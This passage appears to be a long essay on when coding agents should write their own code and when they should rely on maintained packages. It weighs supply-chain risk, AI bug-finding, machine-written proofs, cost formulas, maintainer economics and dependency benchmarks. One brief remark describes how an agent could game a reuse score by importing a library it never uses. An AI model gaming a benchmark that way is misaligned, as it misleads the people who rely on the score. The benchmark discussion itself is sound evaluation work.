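Supporters of local code can reply that a narrow replacement leaves attackers less to exploit. Ding and Stevens's modules have a median size of 31 kilobytes, compared with 700 for the packages they replace. The modules also remove the need for 88 transitive packages, which belong to 128 PyPI accounts.

The number of accounts is probably the most important of these figures, because an attacker who takes over any one of them could publish a malicious release like those of `axios` and LiteLLM. A project that uses local code and installs none of the packages would avoid that release.

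The advantage is less clear for accidental flaws. Ding and Stevens cite a study by Drosos and colleagues (2024) in which the unused parts of Python packages contained more than their share of vulnerabilities. Removing those parts spares developers many advisories, but attackers often couldn't have reached that code anyway. Most of the risk is in the code that does run, and a project that writes its own version replaces old, widely used code with new code. The cache in vinext, for example, was unsafe because it left out a rule that Next.js had.

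### Agents that look for flaws

Agents can also search for vulnerabilities, and they have become very good at it. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Anthropic then used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to examine 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the results as of 22 May:

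| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reports received by maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixes released by the projects | 97 |
| Published advisories | 88 |

Of the model's findings that people checked, 91% were correct, but only 6% of the reports had led to a fix. Some of the reports were presumably recent. Anthropic attributes the low fix rate to a shortage of people to check the findings. Hacktron had the same problem on a smaller scale with vinext. Its system found plenty of bugs but often rated their severity wrongly, so a person had to decide which ones mattered.

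This work mainly benefits shared libraries. Anthropic pays for the search, outside firms check the results, and one fix protects every user who installs it. The programme, which was still running in November (Anthropic, 2026), covers widely used open-source software, so it does nothing for the shop's private code and probably little for an obscure package with a few hundred users.

But the shop can have its own agent audit a thirty-line cache in minutes and fix any flaw the same day, without waiting for a maintainer. If the alternative is an obscure package that nobody checks, the local code may well be safer. This depends on the audit happening, and a developer who doesn't know the agent wrote a cache won't ask for one.

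Private code has some protection because attackers can't read it, but this protection is easy to overestimate. Without seeing any source code, an attacker can send a double-encoded path such as `/%2561dmin` to a thousand websites and check which ones respond.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws that audits and tests can miss, but writing one for a real program used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

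The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing can't try every input, since even an eight-byte input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years. In Anthropic's project, a program turned each fuzz test into a precise statement that the library doesn't crash on any input. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a proof checker called Rocq verified every step.

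According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes and total about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, the XML library that Python includes. The advisory for that error can now reach everyone who uses the library, but each vendored copy still needs its own update.

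The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers 239 entry points into the libraries, in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most servers use other processors, which run different compiled code. The proofs also show only that a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They would not rule out any of the three vinext flaws described above, because a server can give Alice's profile to Bob without crashing.

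A proof that a program is correct also doesn't necessarily cover the software the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes ran fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write and verify that version.

For now, the proofs are another advantage for shared libraries, since a proof that takes a lot of work can serve every user. But the method could also help people who write their own code. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents chose what to prove about three existing programs and produced over 1,200 checked theorems with almost no human work. They also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. In Anthropic's project, Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language, using a tool for verifying Rust code. A short local function should be much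 easier to prove correct than a whole library, and the shop could have an agent redo the proof after every change.

Someone still has to specify what the code should do. For a cache, one rule might be that no customer ever receives an answer stored for another customer. An agent could probably prove that thirty lines of code follow this rule, but only if someone had thought of it first, and vinext's developers had not thought of it.

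## When is a maintained dependency the better choice?

A package and a piece of generated code both keep costing money after the day they enter a project, so a fair comparison has to cover the project's whole life. If the project will run for T years, a package costs

R = I + T × (U + p × L)

and bespoke code costs

B = G + C + T × (K + q × M).

The symbols have these meanings:

- I is the cost of choosing, vetting and integrating the package.
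- U is the yearly cost of following its updates and advisories.
- p is the chance each year that a bad release reaches the project, and L is the loss if one does.
- G is the cost of generating the code, and C is the cost of checking it.
- K is the yearly cost of upkeep.
- q is the chance each year that a flaw the checks missed does harm, and M is the loss if it does.

Take the web shop's cache for exchange rates. Suppose the shop will run for five years and an hour of a developer's time costs $100. The other numbers are invented too:

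| Package | | Own code | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration (I) | $100 | Generation (G) | $10 |
| Updates (U) | $60 a year | Checking (C) | $100 |
| Chance of a bad release (p) | 1 in 10,000 a year | Upkeep (K) | $20 a year |
| Loss from a bad release (L) | $100,000 | Chance that a missed flaw does harm (q) | 1 in 50 a year |
| | | Loss from the flaw (M) | $500 |

The totals are

R = 100 + 5 × (60 + 10) = $450

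B = 10 + 100 + 5 × (20 + 10) = $260.

So the shop should have its agent write the cache. Without an agent, the developer might have needed three hours. G would then have been $300 and B $550, making the package cheaper. Singla and Davis are referring to this change when they say the old calculation needs redoing.

The package can easily become the cheaper choice again. If another part of the shop already uses it, the shop is already paying for the updates and running the risk of a bad release. Using it once more costs only $25, for the fifteen minutes it takes to write the call. The package is also cheaper if a flaw in the shop's own cache would cause a loss of more than $2,400. For example, if a badly written cache filled the server's memory and took the shop offline on a busy afternoon, at a cost of $5,000, B would be $710.

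It's easy to overestimate q, which should include only the flaws that the package would have prevented. A cache package wouldn't stop one customer from seeing another's orders, for example, because the shop's own code sets each entry's label.

The formula also shows when checking pays for itself. Over five years, an hour of checking that costs $100 has to lower q by at least 4 percentage points if the possible loss is $500, but by only 0.02 percentage points if the possible loss is $100,000. It may therefore be reasonable to skip the review of a small cache, but almost never that of a login.

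Agents can also reduce the work of keeping packages up to date, since they can read release notes, install updates and run the tests. In practice, they seem to be adding to it. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) quotes a survey in which 60% of respondents said that AI assistants had increased the number of external packages in their code, and 58% of teams released code faster than security reviews could keep up. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI assistants to more work on updates. These results are consistent with the finding that newer models write more of their own code, because a team that produces twice as much software can end up with more packages even if it uses them for a smaller share of the work.

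### What tips the balance

Needing only a small part of a package favours writing the code instead, because a dependency brings the updates and risks of the whole package, while a project that writes its own code has to generate and check only the part it needs. Ding and Stevens cite an estimate that over 70% of the code in the average Python project's dependencies is never run. That estimate comes from a study of machine-learning systems, which tend to have very large libraries, so the unused share may be lower elsewhere.

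Stability matters because K is small only when the requirement doesn't change. Tax rates and other companies' interfaces change, while the requirement for padding text stays the same.

Testing code against a reference is an easy way to lower q. Developers often have only weak tests for a package's behaviour. Singla and Davis point out that this is tolerable because the package defines the right answer. Once developers delete the package, they need better evidence, such as results from differential testing. If the feature is new, there may be no reference to compare it with.

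Silent errors in a replacement are worse than crashes. Somebody will fix a crash on the first request within the hour, but the losses from slightly wrong totals grow until an accountant or a customer notices.

Speed usually matters less than programmers expect. Ding and Stevens treat a replacement as equal to the original if it takes at most twice as long, because a few microseconds are negligible compared with a network request that takes milliseconds. But a project that does a lot of work that depends on compiled code, such as image processing, should keep the package.

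Transitive packages multiply the risk of a bad release. Ding and Stevens cite a 2025 study in which one declared dependency brought in a median of eight to ten others. If the cache package brought in nine, each as risky as itself, the expected loss would rise from $10 to $100 a year and R from $450 to $900. The number of added packages varies a lot. In Ding and Stevens's measurements, installing `cachetools` added only that package, while installing `pydantic`, which checks the structure of data, added five packages with 14 maintainer accounts in total. The estimate should include only packages that the project doesn't already have.

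A replacement can also fail when other code checks which class an object belongs to. Some of the generated JavaScript objects in Singla and Davis's failed replacements did not pass this check because they came from a new class with the same features. A package whose objects are passed between several libraries is therefore harder to replace than one that takes in text and returns text.

### Five cases

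| Task | How much code? | Does the rule change? | Can a test compare it with a reference? | Worst silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short identifiers | About ten lines | No | Only statistically | Guessable password-reset links |
| In-memory cache | About thirty lines | Rarely | Yes | Old prices |
| Time-zone arithmetic | A lot, plus data | Most years | Only for rules that exist today | Sales and deliveries at the wrong hour |
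| Checking a signature | A few lines around a built-in function | Rarely | Yes, but attacks are easy to leave out | Forged payment confirmations |
| Taking payments | Code alone isn't enough | Often | No | Missing money |

When a program needs an identifier, a coding agent should check the standard library first. JavaScript's `crypto.randomUUID()` produces a secure identifier without a package, but at 36 characters it is too long to read out over the phone. For a short order number, ten lines of local code are fine if they use secure random bytes and choose each character with equal probability.

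The length matters more than who writes the code. With 62 letters and digits, there are 62⁶, or about 57 billion, possible identifiers of six characters. A million random orders form about 500 billion pairs, so the expected number of clashes is

1,000,000² / (2 × 62⁶) ≈ 8.8.

With eight characters, it is about 0.002. A package set to generate six characters would have the same problem, so the shop should also have its database reject duplicates.

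Local code is enough to cache the exchange rates in memory because there are only a few dozen of them. The cache that Fable 5 wrote in Amplifying's test keeps entries for 30 seconds by default, but it deletes an expired entry only when something requests that entry again. If the shop used the same cache for product searches, customers would type many different phrases, and results that nobody requested again would stay in memory until the server ran out. The agent should then either add a size limit or install a package that has one. Adding a second server would be another reason to replace the local cache, since each server would have its own cache and the two could show different prices.

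The shop should use the standard library or a maintained package for time-zone arithmetic. If an agent schedules a reminder for "tomorrow at nine" by adding 24 hours to nine o'clock today, the reminder will arrive at ten when the clocks go forward overnight. An agent could get the current rules right by testing its code against an established library, but it can't test for rules that governments haven't announced yet, such as Mexico's abolition of daylight saving time before it was announced. Python's `zoneinfo` and JavaScript's `Intl` get their rules from the public time-zone database, so the shop only has to keep its copy of the database up to date. The agent can still write the shop's own rules, such as when a sale ends.

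**Checking a signature.** When a customer pays, the payment company sends the shop a message saying so. The shop must check that the message is genuine, or anyone could order for free. The message therefore often carries a signature, typically 32 bytes calculated from its text and a secret key that only the company and the shop know. (Cryptographers call this a message authentication code and reserve the word "signature" for methods with a public key.)

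The obvious code calculates the expected signature and compares it with the received one using an ordinary equals sign. That comparison may stop at the first byte that differs, so a guess with more correct leading bytes takes very slightly longer to reject. An attacker who could measure the difference could work out the signature byte by byte. This would take at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 different guesses, each repeated many times for reliable timing, instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. Ordinary tests would not catch this flaw, and tests that used only genuine messages would not even catch a function that accepted every message.

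An agent can safely call the functions that Python and Node.js include for calculating the value and comparing it in constant time, but it shouldn't write the calculation itself. The payment company's own package is usually better, because it can also reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

The shop needs an outside company to take payments, because moving money requires agreements with banks and card networks. If the shop sells $200,000 worth of goods a year and pays 3% in fees, it spends $6,000. An agent can't save that money by writing code, since any other way of accepting cards also costs something. It can save a little by comparing providers, and it should write the code specific to the shop, such as code that calculates the total and records which orders the customer has paid for.

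### Services and a later switch

The formula for packages also works for hosted services, with a few additions. I includes opening an account, U includes fees, and L includes an outage or a sudden price increase. The service's code doesn't run inside the project unless the service also needs a package there, but the project's data may be sent to the service. This is an advantage for payments, because card numbers can go straight to the payment company and the shop never has to store them. The shop may not want to send data to an error tracking service, because a report about a failed order can contain the customer's name and address.

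A library that runs inside the project can avoid the need to open an account with an outside service and send it data. For the login in Amplifying's Next.js project, Fable 5 picked the open-source library Better Auth five times. It picked the hosted service Clerk once and ranked it second ten times. According to Amplifying's summary, Fable 5 chose Better Auth because it keeps the data in the project's own database and needs no outside service or API keys. The developers still have to run and update the library.

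Agents have also made it easier to run open-source services on one's own servers, but *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026) reports that AI tools create over 60% of new databases at Supabase, a hosted service whose code anyone may run. An agent can set up a database in minutes, but somebody has to keep it running around the clock. The visible part of a service is often cheap to build. An employee of the database company Neon used an agent to rebuild the company's control panel in about half a day for around $100, to make the point that customers pay for the system behind it.

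If the decision is close, the shop can make it easy to reverse by putting the choice behind an interface, a small set of functions that the rest of the program calls. Suppose 40 places in the shop's code need the cache. If they all call the shop's own `getRate` function instead of calling `lru-cache` directly, a developer can switch to Redis by editing one file rather than all 40 places. Fable 5 often writes code this way. For example, one of its error trackers lets a developer connect Sentry with a single call to `setTransport()`.

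The interface has to suit the later product as well as the first one. A JavaScript program can read a local cache immediately but has to wait for Redis. If `getRate` returns a plain number today, all 40 callers will have to change when it starts returning a promise. The agent can avoid this by making the function asynchronous from the start. An interface also doesn't move stored data, so changing the login system may still force every customer to choose a new password. Interfaces take time to write and read, and a project that will never have a second server can do without this one.

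### Reuse, copy, regenerate or build

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation group, takes the most cautious position. Under its sample instructions for AI code assistants (OpenSSF, 2025), the assistant should use popular, trusted libraries for common tasks and avoid obscure ones when the standard library or a well-known package would do. It should install libraries with the official package manager instead of copying snippets, state their versions, and prefer the latest stable release. For cryptography, it should use high-level libraries and never write its own. It should also use constant-time comparisons and test with bad input, both of which the signature check needs.

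The best argument for this policy is that a package manager records dependencies, so they can be checked against security advisories, while pasted functions have no such record. The policy also works for developers who can't judge the generated code. But "common tasks" is vague, and an agent that took it literally would install a package to pad a string. The advice to prefer the latest release also needs a waiting period after each release, as the malicious versions of `keyv` showed. OpenSSF says its recommendations combine expert opinion with the literature, and it invites people to experiment with them.

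Others would copy small pieces of code, following the Go proverb that Cox quotes. Ding and Stevens call copying a legitimate alternative to packages and mention that Google keeps all its outside code in its own repository. Thousands of projects may already have run the exact code in a copied function, which is a clear advantage over a generated one. If the ten lines the shop needs don't depend on the rest of their package, and the package has a permissive licence, copying them with the copyright notice is safer than asking an agent to write something similar.

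OpenSSF objects that copied code misses later fixes. This is a serious problem for an XML parser but not for a finished ten-line function. Google can afford to pay people to update its copies, but a small company usually can't.

Regeneration makes more sense when a developer can't easily separate the useful part from the rest of the package. Singla and Davis recommend it for uses that are narrow, stable and well tested, with a person reviewing the result. Narrow use makes the code easier to generate and check, stability reduces upkeep, and tests reduce the chance of a hidden flaw. Singla and Davis advise against regeneration for complex frameworks, subtle behaviour and security-sensitive logic.

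Their own discussion contains the best objection to regenerating a package. A popular package accumulates knowledge as well as code, because users report odd cases and maintainers clarify what should happen. A project that keeps the package gets this knowledge with each update. A replacement contains only what was known on the day the agent wrote it, so the project's developers have to follow the original and decide whether each change matters. If they do this carefully, they may save very little work. Regeneration therefore makes the most sense for packages that hardly change, and many of those are also small enough to copy.

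Some practitioners go further and build most of their small tools themselves. jedi.be's *Building My Own Tools Instead of Reusing* argues that writing code now takes far less effort, while understanding someone else's code takes as much as before. When the author needs a small program to connect two services, building exactly the right tool is faster than learning a library and adapting to its design. The author also reports having to point Claude Code to existing tools because it doesn't suggest them on its own.

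This is convincing for a disposable tool that only one person uses, because T is short and a flaw does little damage. The claim about understanding is weaker, since an agent can also read a library's documentation and explain it. Generated code is also someone else's code to everyone except the person who requested it. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of AI use in open-source projects, developers rated other people's AI-generated code as harder to maintain than their own. Another objection, raised in the essay itself, is that rewriting everything wastes tokens, and the expense may eventually push agents back towards reuse.

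As a compromise, Bleasel suggests keeping the package but having an agent fix or adapt a private copy when the maintainers won't. This gives the user more control without starting from scratch, but the copy falls behind unless someone merges later changes. Even a complete rebuild can still depend on the original package's developers. Cloudflare has released version 1.0 of vinext, its replacement for Next.js, and has agents that follow changes to Next.js every day.

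### What happens to the maintainers?

Both formulas cover only the project making the choice. If thousands of projects stop reading a package's documentation, reporting bugs or paying for support, its maintainers may stop working on it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this effect. It defines "vibe coding" as an agent choosing and assembling open-source packages while the user has little or no contact with their maintainers.

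In the model, a programmer pays to build software without knowing how good it will be. After seeing the result, the programmer publishes it only if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward depends on the number of users, and can be money, reputation or a job offer. Each user chooses one package and then uses it either directly or through an agent. Published software also makes new software cheaper to build, so any growth or decline in published software reinforces itself.

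The share of users who choose the agent is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ).

Here ζ is how productive the agent makes them compared with direct use, and θ is how readily they switch. With θ = 3, half of them use the agent when the two ways are equally productive (ζ = 1), and 70% use it when the agent is a third more productive.

Everything then depends on who uses agents. In the short run, Koren and colleagues assume that only the programmers who build packages do, so their costs fall and their rewards stay the same. In the long run, the users do too, and the model assumes that a user who works through an agent brings the maintainer nothing. The reward per user is then multiplied by 1 − v. Putting the paper's preferred values into its formulas, with v at 70%, gives these changes:

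| | Only package developers use agents | Users also use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages published | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of published packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The loss is so large because agents make building a package only about 12% cheaper in this calculation, while the reward per user falls by 70%. The number of new projects can hold steady only if that reward falls by no more than 11%. To close the gap, users who work through agents would have to bring in 84% as much as direct users, or maintainers would have to get 84% of their income from sources that don't depend on how people use the package.

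Koren and colleagues borrow some of their values from other fields, including one from video games for how easily users change packages. Their result depends much more on the assumption that agent users contribute nothing than on these values. If existing software contributed twice as much to building new software as they assume, the sustainable fall in reward would rise from 11% to only about 20%.

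Tailwind, a popular tool for styling web pages, fits that assumption well. Its creator reported in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80%, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. Tailwind advertised its paid products to readers of the documentation, and agents had made reading it unnecessary.

*Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* fairly objects to this assumption, since most open-source projects don't make money this way. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organizations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly by paying employees to work on it, and those employers don't necessarily care how many people visit the documentation. A Linux Foundation survey of 225 founders and leaders also found that 72% of commercial open-source companies considered AI's effect on them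 positive overall, while 8% considered it negative. Their main sources of income were support, hosting and paid extra features. But the survey covers companies that are still in business, and it provides little evidence about volunteers who maintain small packages.

The model also keeps the total number of users fixed, but agents let many more people build software, and some of them will still visit the project's website or hire its author. With 70% of users working through agents, the total would have to roughly triple to keep the number of new projects steady. That is a lot of growth, but it's not absurd for a technology that lets people program without training.

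More importantly here, the model also leaves out users who have an agent write the code instead of choosing a package. If many users did this, maintainers would lose them and any payment based on use. But a maintainer who depends on attention would lose little when an agent replaces a package it would otherwise have installed silently, because silent installs don't bring the maintainer much attention either.

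Finally, the model treats the cost of maintaining a published package as fixed. The number of published packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by this cost, so if agents reduced the cost by 70% as well, the number wouldn't fall. In *AI made open source fun again*, Ben Balter (2026) describes a case where the cost fell sharply. Balter had nearly given up on a 15-year-old WordPress plugin, making only seven changes in 2023, until agents took over the chores, though Balter still reads every change they make.

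AI has given some maintainers more work. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that AI halves coding time, but also that respondents considered 25% of incoming pull requests to be "AI slop", or careless generated work. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a warning that this extra reviewing falls on many projects without reliable funding. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, has stopped paying contributors through its programme, and that projects including Rust and curl are tightening their contribution rules. A team that wants to help a package it relies on should send money or a carefully checked bug report, because an unreviewed patch from its agent may take more of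 the maintainer's time than it saves.

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay maintainers a share of subscription revenue based on how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. This addresses the right problem, since AI companies can already see which packages their agents load. But it would also reward package authors for getting agents to install packages that projects don't need, and it would pay nothing for code that an agent learned from and then rewrote. Grants to widely used projects avoid rewarding unnecessary installs, though somebody has to decide who deserves the grants.

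### Do agents entrench old favourites?

New packages are also at a disadvantage because models learn from existing code, which contains thousands of examples of an established library and perhaps none of its new competitor. If agents therefore choose the established library, they produce more examples of it for the next models to learn from. Hackaday reads Koren and colleagues' paper as a warning that starting a new open-source project will become much harder. Polars was absent from the eight older models' answers despite its growing popularity, which is consistent with this disadvantage.

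Amplifying's results are mixed. Between its February test and the one with Fable 5, the most common choice changed in six of 19 categories. For database work in the Next.js project, Fable 5 chose the newer Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once. It never mentioned Redux, long the standard way to manage data in JavaScript applications. But GitHub Actions and Stripe became even more dominant.

Training data can't explain every preference either. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same training cutoff, but they chose the same tool for only 80% of the prompts that both answered. When asked for a feature-flag service, Fable 5 recommended PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 split its recommendations among three companies.

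These changes don't rule out entrenchment, because Drizzle was already popular with human programmers before the models' training data ended. The harder test will be a package that appears when agents write most new code and few people are left to try it first. For such a package to be adopted, agents would need to search for new libraries and compare them instead of choosing from memory. It would also need to be more than a small utility, since an agent that can write a cache in a minute has little reason to look for a better one.

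## How can an agent's choice be tested?

Suppose a payment company sends the shop signed messages, and three agents each write code to check the signatures. One calls the cryptography library the shop already has, another installs a second library for the same job, and the third writes its own cryptographic code. All three programs pass tests that include both genuine and altered messages.

The hand-written signature check may still be dangerous. In ECDSA, a common signature method, a signature is a pair of numbers, and the checker has to reject any signature that contains a zero. Java's built-in checker omitted that step from version 15 until a fix in April 2022, so it accepted an all-zero signature for any message. Tests without a zero signature would not catch the same flaw in an agent's code, nor would they catch the needless second library.

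### The design of DepDec-Bench

In January 2026, Singla and colleagues proposed DepDec-Bench, a benchmark that would score the choice as well as the tests. Each task gives the agent a fixed copy of a repository and a request, and the agent returns its changes. There are four families of tasks:

| Situation | What a good solution does |
|---|---|
| The project already has a suitable dependency | Calls it |
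| The project lacks something that a package should supply | Adds an approved package in a permitted version |
| A package would work but isn't needed | Uses the standard library or the project's own code |
| The task requires a version change | Avoids banned versions and those with known vulnerabilities |

An agent can do each task with or without a policy in the prompt, such as "no new dependencies". When the prompt has no policy, the benchmark applies its own rules. An agent that does well only with the policy can follow instructions but doesn't choose well by itself.

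However, scoring against hidden rules can be unfair. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must check an ECDSA signature, and it passes if it uses a cryptography library from an approved list it can't see. An agent that writes its own cryptography deserves to fail, but one that chose a sound library missing from the list would fail too, and that wouldn't be evidence of poor judgement. The hidden rules should therefore be ones that nearly any experienced developer would accept.

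Many projects keep their policies in a file, such as a contributor guide. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether agents comply with such policies. Even with explicit instructions to search for them, agents did so in only 28.9% of runs. Supplying the policies in advance raised compliance by 8.75% on average, so failing to find the policies was only part of the problem.

Besides the test results, DepDec-Bench would report five scores:

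- **Reuse:** whether the solution uses a suitable dependency that the project already has.
- **Needless additions:** whether it adds a package when existing dependencies or the standard library would do.
- **Compliance:** whether new or updated packages respect the lists of approved and banned ones.
- **Known vulnerabilities:** whether any chosen version had a published advisory on the task's reference date.
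- **Size of the repair:** whether the nearest safe version is a patch, minor or major upgrade away.

The benchmark would credit reuse only with evidence that the dependency ran, such as a log of the modules the program loaded during the tests. Otherwise an agent could import the Python date library `dateutil`, parse dates with its own code, and still get credit.

To test whether new code uses a dependency, the benchmark would have to record which functions that code calls, and its tests would have to run the code. A log of loaded modules isn't quite enough, because an unused import also loads the module, and so can another package, as when pandas loads `dateutil`. Ma and colleagues instead look for calls in the source, which works without good tests but also counts calls that never run.

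DepDec-Bench doesn't seem to exist yet. Singla's May 2026 thesis still listed building this kind of benchmark as future work, and there seem to have been no release or model scores since.

### Three solutions to one task

One of the paper's example tasks is to fix failing tests for dates in ISO 8601, the international standard for writing dates and times. The project already has `dateutil`, and the policy forbids new dependencies.

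Suppose the project runs on Python 3.10 and receives dates from several suppliers. The suppliers write half past nine on 2 March 2026 as `2026-03-02T09:30:00Z`, as `20260302T0930Z`, or as `2026-W10-1T09:30Z`, where `W10-1` means the first day of week 10. One agent calls `dateutil.parser.isoparse`, which reads all three formats. Another installs a second date library and types an old version number from memory. That version has a published vulnerability, which a minor upgrade would fix. A third writes its own 60-line parser.

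| | Calls `dateutil` | Installs a second library | Writes a parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reuse | Yes | No | No |
| Needless additions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Known vulnerability | No | Yes | No |
| Repair | None | Minor upgrade | None |

By these scores, the second library is clearly the worst choice. The home-made parser is harder to rank because only its reuse score differs from the best solution's. Averaging the five scores would put it near the top, even though the paper counts rewriting the parsing logic as a failure. The scores also don't measure how well the parser works. For instance, 2026 has 53 weeks, so `2026-W53-5` is a valid way to write 1 January 2027. A parser that assumes every year has 52 weeks would reject it, and the project's tests might not include that date.

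### The same task without the dependency

Now remove `dateutil` from the project but keep the request and the tests. The right answer changes, and it also depends on the policy:

| | No new dependencies | Approved packages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `dateutil` is present | Call it | Call it |
| `dateutil` is absent | Write a parser | Install `dateutil` in a safe version |

The 60-line parser that was a failure in the original project is the right solution if `dateutil` is missing and the policy forbids new dependencies. As a next step, Singla and colleagues plan to create pairs of cases like these, in which only the repository differs.

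Scoring tasks in pairs can distinguish judgement from habit. Suppose a benchmark allows approved packages and has 100 pairs of projects, where one project in each pair already has the dependency and the other lacks it. One agent always installs a new package, so it is right in the 100 projects that lack the dependency and wrong in the 100 that have it. Another agent examines each project but often misreads it, and is right half the time in each group. Both agents score 50% when tasks are scored separately. But the first agent never gets both projects in a pair right, while the second does so in about 25 pairs if its errors are independent.

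A pair also keeps the difficulty of the request constant. If an agent consistently behaves differently in the two projects over several runs, the dependency's presence must be the cause. Two unrelated tasks can't show this, because they differ in many other ways.

The choice of package matters too. An agent might run `pip install python-dateutil` out of habit. If the project already has the package, the command changes nothing, and the agent gets full credit for reuse without having checked what was installed. A better pair would use a suitable but less well-known library, such as `isodate`, so that an agent working from memory would add the wrong one. Whoever builds the pair also has to check the lock file, since removing `dateutil` from the manifest has little effect if pandas still depends on it.

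### Extending the same code again and again

Each of these tasks ends after one change, before a bad choice has had time to cause trouble. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents extend their own code over 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent starts a new session with only its earlier code and a new specification, which describes what the program must do but not how to organize it. The agent never sees the tests.

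One problem in SlopCodeBench is to build a code search tool. The first version searches Python files for text. Later the tool must support JavaScript and C++, match patterns in the structure of the code, and fix what it finds. The last stage adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote its own parser for each earlier language must now write three more, while one that installed a parsing library such as Tree-sitter may only need to add the new grammars. SlopCodeBench doesn't score that choice, but it measures the quality of the resulting code in two ways.

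**Erosion** measures how much of the program's complexity sits in overly complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a program might have two 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, and one 100-line function with a complexity of 20. The masses are 16, 16 and 200, so erosion is 200/232, or 0.86. If a developer split the big function into four, each with a complexity of 5, erosion would fall to zero.

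**Verbosity** is the share of lines that repeat other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

In the original tests of 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Duplicated code grew by 96% from start to finish, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. Verbosity therefore grew mostly because the agents failed to reuse code. Prompts that warned against sloppy code made the agents' initial code cleaner but did little to slow the decline in quality.

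Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 Python repositories. The repositories averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories. However, the repositories contain different programs from the benchmark's, and many have had years of review, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would do on the same 36 problems.

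The benchmark's public results now cover newer models. The table shows six of the 34 runs listed on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* on 21 November 2026. The list did not yet include any runs for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and effort setting | Stages passed, including all earlier tests | Stages passed, new tests only | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
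| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best result under the strict rule, but it passed only 32 stages, compared with 29 for the older GPT-5.5, and a gap of three could easily be chance. Its code improved more clearly, as it is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's, though no less eroded. With more effort, Opus 5.5 wrote cleaner code but cost four times as much and passed slightly fewer stages.

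The strict rule makes agents look worse than they are, because a small mistake in an early stage can make every later stage fail. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only what the specification explicitly asks for, in 74% of stages.

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a wider range of work. Its 112 long tasks come from open-source projects, university courses and research code in eight programming languages, and the agent must keep passing earlier tests as it proceeds. The best combination, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with an outer loop that kept restarting unfinished work, completed 25%. Even on the parts they eventually got right, agents made changes 1.58 to 2.54 times as long as the reference solutions. The agents also wrote few tests of their own, so they had little protection against breaking earlier work.

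Claude Code broke 7.1% of the requirements it had already met, while the much simpler mini-SWE-agent broke only 0.2%. The lower rate doesn't count in mini-SWE-agent's favour, because that agent had met so few requirements that it had little to break.

### When experts disagree and registries change

Singla and colleagues accept that some of their tasks may have no single right answer. In the date task, for example, the built-in `datetime.fromisoformat` can read all three of the suppliers' formats from Python 3.11 onward. Some developers would use it because it needs no package, while others would call `dateutil` because the rest of the project does. The paper's rule requires a call to `isoparse`, so it would fail a sensible solution that uses the built-in function.

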